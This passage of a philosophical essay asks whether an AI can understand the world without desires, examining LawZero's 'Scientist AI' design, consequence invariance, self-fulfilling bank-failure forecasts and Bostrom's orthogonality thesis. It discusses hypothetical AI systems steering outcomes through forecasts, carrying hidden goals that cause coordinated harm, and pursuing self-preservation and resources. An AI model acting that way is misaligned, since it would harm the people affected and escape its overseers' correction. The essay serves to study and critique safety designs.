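Responsibility matters because a person who makes a claim has to answer for it. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) similarly distinguishes understanding as an inner state from understanding as a commitment to other people, and doubts that such a commitment is possible without human involvement. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses Heidegger's ideas to argue that models make up false statements because they lack any existential grounding. That can't fully explain error, since people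 who care about the truth also misremember things.

If Haugeland is right, a model that cares about nothing understands nothing. So if believing something requires understanding it, a model can't have beliefs without desires. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* similarly argues that a speaker's intentions help determine what words mean on a given occasion, so a model without intentions produces meaningless words. Even if that is right, the model's internal states might still represent things.

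The usual reply to Haugeland is that using information competently and correcting mistakes is enough for understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) emphasises answering well, admitting ignorance and giving explanations, and criticises the models of its time for failing at the last two. None of these abilities obviously requires care. The retired historian who lost all interest in 1914 could still have them, and so could a model that explained the silence at dinner and then revised its explanation on learning that the host and guest had planned the whole thing as a joke.

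Haugeland could answer that the historian still cares about other things. But a model can apparently track what matters to a person without anything mattering to it. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from someone who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When they raised the dose from safe to life-threatening, activity along the "terrified" vector increased, although the person still sounded happy. The model represented the danger, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it was afraid for the person or for itself.

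A defender of Haugeland could say that the model learnt what an overdose is from people who wanted to live, so its understanding depends on care. That is plausible, but those people would be the ones who care. A model's states, like the fuel gauge's, could get their content from people's desires even if the model had no desires itself. The model is also a better candidate for having beliefs than the gauge, because it can draw conclusions from what it represents and revise them when someone points out a mistake.

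## Could an AI understand the world and want nothing?

If language models get their apparent preferences from human writing and from ratings of their replies, a developer could try to build a system without either influence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict things but pursue no goals. That year Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing the idea. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hold that understanding of any depth can be separated from preference about how the world unfolds. In effect, they claim that a mind without desires is possible and that engineers should try to build one.

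They ask us to imagine a theoretical scientist who knows the laws of nature and doesn't mind which outcomes they produce. They compare this scientist to Spinoza's rational person, but that person still strives to understand. They then describe a machine that wants less than either. It is supposed to lack even the desire to understand, because it doesn't want any understanding beyond what it can deduce from the data it already has.

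### Three parts of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each of which is a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to have preferences about one's surroundings and to favour behaviour that fits them.
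- *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently.

They want a machine that is highly intelligent but has few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. Even a brilliant schemer cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and a machine with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them one way rather than another.

They call a system goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By this test, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that learns to classify things only by fitting probabilities to its data is not. They say the same program would have a preference if its designer gave one class double weight.

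This last example is doubtful. Suppose that half the days in the program's records were wet. With ordinary training, it will give rain a probability of 1/2. If its errors on wet days count double, the answer that minimises its errors becomes:

(2 × 1/2) / (2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 2/3

The market trader's choices fitted either of these credences, depending on how much wet days mattered to her. The program's designer may care more about wet days, but the program only outputs 2/3, and it is at least as natural to say that the designer's preference gave it a false belief. The designer could also have got 2/3 by entering every wet day in the records twice, and the program would then have learnt in the ordinary way from what looked like observations. So we have to decide what a fair set of records would be before we can apply the test.

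The test also covers only preferences about the environment, so a system that wanted to know the facts, whatever they turned out to be, might count as having no goals.

### Separating facts from claims

Human writing is risky training material for a neutral AI. People write to persuade, entertain or get help, and much of what they write is false, so a system that learns to continue their sentences may pick up their aims as well as their mistakes. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore rewrite the training text to attribute claims to their sources, which they call *contextualization*. The false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true claim that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth pages, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim that the Earth is flat, while a system trained on attributed text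 would mainly learn more about the people who write such pages.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter version. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results go into the data as facts. Everything else goes in as an act of communication, with a note of who said it, where and when. Even "Hello!" becomes the fact that a certain person said hello. The system's central component, the *Predictor*, learns to give a probability to any statement in the factual form. When someone makes a claim, its truth is a hidden variable that may help explain why they made it.

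This bears on the doubt about whether a language model represents Paris or only what people write about Paris. The Predictor must distinguish the two, because "Paris is in France" and "a guidebook states that Paris is in France" are separate statements with separate probabilities. But that is not enough for the first statement to be about Paris. The hidden variable behind the guidebooks might be "educated people agree that Paris is in France", which would explain the texts about as well and differ from the truth only where educated people are wrong.

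Bengio and colleagues accept that factual wording does not guarantee the intended meaning. They expect the variable to end up representing the truth because a single fact can explain measurements, translations and many people's reports more simply than separate facts about each source. This seems likely for facts about Paris, which plenty of measurements confirm, but less certain for someone's intentions, which nobody can measure directly.

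### Training that ignores consequences

Attributing claims to sources is meant to keep the system from adopting other people's goals. The system could also acquire goals of its own if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's remedy is *consequence invariance*, the rule that no training signal may depend on a prediction's effects. Training may correct the Predictor for giving an event a probability that the evidence does not support, but may not reward it for making the event happen. Developers also may not choose between versions by how their forecasts turned out after release. The rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results. It still allows questions about consequences, including those of the Predictor's own answers.

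Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider rearrangements of all possible futures that leave the past and every prior probability unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats each predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike.

In one example, a point moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. A forecaster announces the probability that the next step will be to the right, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A forecaster that wanted the point to reach 10 could announce 3/4 whenever the point was to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. One that wanted the point at 0 could do the same around 0.

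| Position | Forecast of a step right, aiming for 10 | Forecast of a step right, aiming for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Here the rearrangement swaps left and right, so an invariant forecaster must give a step to the right at 5 the same probability as a step to the left at −5. The forecaster that steers the point towards 10 gives them 3/4 and 1/4, which breaks the rule. The one that steers it towards 0 gives them both 1/4, which satisfies the rule, although it steers just as persistently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An invariant forecaster can still favour a position that is special in its world, as 0 is here. In a variant where the line is a circle and the point starts at a random position, no position is special, so an invariant forecaster can't steer towards any of them.

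Bengio and colleagues also require only the training itself to be invariant, not the Predictor at every stage of training. A network with random settings has no coherent goals, and neither does an ideally trained one, which gives every statement the probability that the evidence supports. The danger is that goals develop in between. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. But they say nobody can calculate either number in practice.

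Bengio and colleagues think R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor is monitoring a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. The illustration is still misleading, because a hidden goal could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once, just as one dishonest accountant can falsify 10,000 entries. The risk then depends on how likely such a goal is to arise. They can reply that a random network is unlikely to have one and that nothing in training rewards it, but the exponent of 10,000 does not support that reply.

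### Forecasts that make themselves true

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result of a game. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. A system that only makes forecasts can't throw a game, but people may act on its forecasts.

Suppose an AI announces the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. If it announces less than 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 80%. Either 5% or 80% would therefore be an accurate announcement.

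A common way to score forecasts is *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. The expected scores of the two accurate forecasts are:

Announcing 5%: −0.05 × ln 0.05 − 0.95 × ln 0.95 = 0.20

Announcing 80%: −0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50

So if training scores announcements by what happens after them, it will favour announcing 5%. It will even favour announcing 30%, which is inaccurate, over announcing 80%, because 30% keeps depositors calm and has an expected score of 0.40. The training favours whichever reaction from depositors makes the bank's fate easier to predict, even if that reaction is bad for the bank. If the chance of failure were 20% when depositors stayed calm and 95% when they panicked, the same training would favour the panic. A system that learnt this would be disposed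 to make the world more predictable. On an action-based theory, that disposition is a desire about how the world turns out, even though the system's developers only asked for accuracy.

Fornasiere and colleagues would avoid this by asking only counterfactual questions during training. How likely would the bank be to fail if you announced 5%? What if you announced 80%? Here the correct answers are 5% and 80%. The system can give both without affecting the bank, because each question specifies an announcement and nobody has to make that announcement. The system can also work out that announcing 30% would lead to a 5% chance of failure, so 30% would be a bad forecast to publish.

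Bengio and colleagues call it an open problem to accurately evaluate forecasts that can change the outcome. If the system announces a 5% chance that a bank will fail and the bank survives, nobody learns what would have happened had it announced 80%. The system must estimate that from other banks and other announcements, and no later event will directly correct its estimate. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect what they predict, and adding the results to the training data. That would help only if depositors in a real panic behave enough like the people or programs in the artificial ones.

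Even with perfect answers, something has to choose between publishing 5% and publishing 80%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could be made without considering the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". This most naturally means the forecast closest to even odds. On that reading, the rule picks 80%, and the bank will probably fail.

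By their own test, this rule may not count as a preference, since it treats failure and survival alike. If the accurate forecasts had been 20% and 95%, it would have picked 20%. Like the forecaster that steers towards 0, it favours the middle over either side, so it reliably makes the world less certain than it could have been. Despite this regularity, the rule is probably not a desire, although its effect on depositors is hardly neutral. Ward requires that a directive state can reach the same outcome in different ways, and the rule only chooses between forecasts that are already accurate. A system that wanted uncertainty might also start rumours about other banks.

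A forecaster that tossed a coin would not favour either forecast, but the result would still determine whether there was a panic. Refusing to answer might also cause one, if depositors took silence as bad news. The forecaster may have no preference between the outcomes, but in this case anything it does can affect which one occurs.

Bengio and colleagues now leave the choice of forecast to ordinary program code outside the Predictor. The code must use criteria that people can inspect, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which here would be 5%. That criterion is an openly stated preference, and the Predictor stays neutral because the preference is in the code instead.

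### What LawZero has built so far

The Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and they specify what contextualization has to achieve without giving a finished method. The only experiment on LawZero's *Research* page concerns existing language models. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during the processing of a sentence, and the models could identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This result may be important for safety, but it does not show whether a machine can understand the world without wanting anything.

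LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its mathematical argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The team is proposing experiments to test those assumptions. One would retrain an ordinary language model on attributed text to see whether it becomes safer or more accurate, although the real Predictor would start from a random network. Researchers could also search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

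Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars to the project, and Germany has announced 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*.

### Can it understand causes without experimenting?

Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug recover more often. The drug may work, or doctors may tend to give it to healthier patients. If both theories fit every record, researchers would usually decide between them by running a trial that gives the drug to randomly chosen patients. The Scientist AI doesn't run trials. When two theories fit the data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions. If one theory gives a new patient a 90% chance of recovering with the drug and the other gives her 50%, the Scientist AI will predict 70%.

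That is the right answer on the evidence, and the system can learn from trials that other people run. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learnt it from others. But somebody has to want to run the trials. What the rats learnt in Blodgett's maze depended on where they chose to go. The Scientist AI's learning depends instead on what other people chose to investigate, so it could be free of desire only because those people have desires.

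A more radical objection is that we would have no concept of a cause if we did not act. Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that we get this concept from our experience of doing one thing in order to bring about another. If they are right, a system that never acts might learn every correlation and still not understand what a cause is. But people also understand causes that nobody can control, such as the causes of earthquakes, by comparing them with causes they can control. A machine could perhaps do the same, starting from descriptions of people's actions. This would work only if the machine could understand those descriptions without ever having acted, and Menzies and Price do not settle whether it could.

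A system with no drive to settle open questions might also understand less than one with such a drive. If it learnt of Green's alpine flower growing on a beach, it would give each possible explanation a probability and stop, whereas the botanist would test the soil. He would end up knowing more, but he might not understand the original evidence any better, and the system could catch up if someone gave it his results.

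The objection is stronger when applied to thinking than to gathering new evidence. Even a fixed body of data supports far more conclusions than any machine can work out, so something has to decide which to pursue. In the Scientist AI, a second component, the *generator*, proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the Predictor judges them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the generator need not be neutral, because a neutral Predictor can reject its bad arguments. But the Predictor can only assess what it receives, so the generator could still influence the answer by leaving out a good hypothesis.

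Bengio and colleagues would also let the wider system search databases and run programs if this makes its answer to the current question more accurate. They would judge a component that learns to choose such tools by whether it improves the Predictor's fit to the evidence, not by whether it changes the world. This component resembles the active inference agent with no preferred outcomes, which went wherever it would learn most. If that agent had an epistemic desire, so does a component that keeps searching until it has a better answer. The desire might be quite safe, since it concerns one question at a time and people can inspect the searches. But a system with such a component tries to resolve ambiguity, and a system without one may miss conclusions that its own data support.

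### When a forecast is also a move

Suppose someone asks the Predictor how likely White would be to win a chess game after each legal move, and a short program then plays the move with the highest probability. The Predictor and the program together play to win, so the whole system is an agent. If we change "highest" to "lowest" in the program, the system plays to lose, even though the Predictor's answers stay the same.

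Bengio and colleagues rightly accept the objection that a system which ranks moves becomes an agent when someone uses its answers as moves. They say that a system can be agentic as a whole even if its Predictor is not. The example supports the claim that the Predictor is neutral, since the same answers serve opposite goals. It is much weaker evidence that the Predictor is safe, because anyone with access to it could add a goal in a line of code. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to restrict access and to stop the public asking about the behaviour of agents, since someone could carry out whatever the system predicted that an expert chemist would do.

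LawZero's own safeguard also combines predictions with a goal. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would increase the risk of certain harms, compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The Predictor does not care whether anyone is poisoned; the goal comes from the designers, who listed poisoning as a harm and set a limit on the risk.

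It is less clear whether the Predictor has beliefs when we consider it apart from the people and programs that use it. It keeps no record of earlier questions and does nothing between them. On Stalnaker's theory, it can't have beliefs in any useful sense without desires that they help it satisfy. Its answers might still have content because of what its users want, as the lookout's flags did. If learning from measurements is enough to give its states content, and being able to draw many different conclusions from them is enough for belief, then it has beliefs but no desires of its own.

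### Any goal, or none?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could therefore be far cleverer than any human and care only about making paperclips. The thesis may seem to show that intelligence is motivationally neutral.

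Bostrom's thesis is a weaker form of independence. The belief that one is in agony may be a counterexample to independence, but the paperclip maker might never be in agony, or might want paperclips more than relief. Bostrom points out that his thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation, because even if some beliefs can move people by themselves, a very intelligent agent might lack those beliefs or have stronger desires.

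Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, and leaves open whether something intelligent could have none. Even if an intelligent agent could have any goal, it might need to have some goal, just as a triangle can be any size but must have some size. A mind without desires might also be possible even if the orthogonality thesis were false. Perhaps all minds with desires would want the same things once they were intelligent enough, while a mind that started with none would never acquire any.

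The difference matters to LawZero because Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. The paperclip maker would want to survive, keep its goal and get more resources, and so might a machine that wanted only to make accurate predictions. This is a reason to try to build a machine with no goals, not just one with a harmless goal.

The British philosopher Nick Land rejects orthogonality. In blog posts from 2013 and 2014, he argues that supposed means, such as becoming more intelligent, are the only goals that matter in the long run, because a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that pursues anything else. Defenders of orthogonality often say that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Land imagines a different pill, which would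 make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the "will-to-think", and he thinks refusing it is self-defeating, since we have nothing better than intelligence for working out what we should do.

Refusing might be a mistake, but it is hard to see why it would be self-defeating. A mother could turn down a pill that might stop her loving her children while knowing exactly what she was giving up. Land's argument from competition is better, but even if it is right, it shows only that the Scientist AI may lose to systems that go looking for answers, not that such an AI is impossible. Engineers could also keep improving a machine that had no wish to improve itself.

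In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that values don't vary freely with intelligence but don't all converge on one goal either. One reason is that as a mind learns more, it may give up the concepts it used to think about its goals. A woman who wants to please the god of a river might come to believe that there is only a river. She may then start to care about the river itself, or about her ancestors' customs, and her new beliefs don't determine which. Taylor's view is compatible with independence because she is describing how minds tend to develop, not what is possible.

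Taylor also doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs and values, which is a more serious problem for the Scientist AI. No real mind has time to work everything out, so its beliefs depend partly on which questions it has pursued. If those choices always reflect something like a value, engineers can't build a system that has beliefs but no values. The generator is the obvious place to look for such a value. Researchers could train two generators on the same data, reward one for finding good hypotheses about medicine and the other for good hypotheses about finance, and then ask both systems about the weather. If their answers kept diverging even with plenty of time to think, what each generator had learnt to look for would be affecting its system's beliefs.
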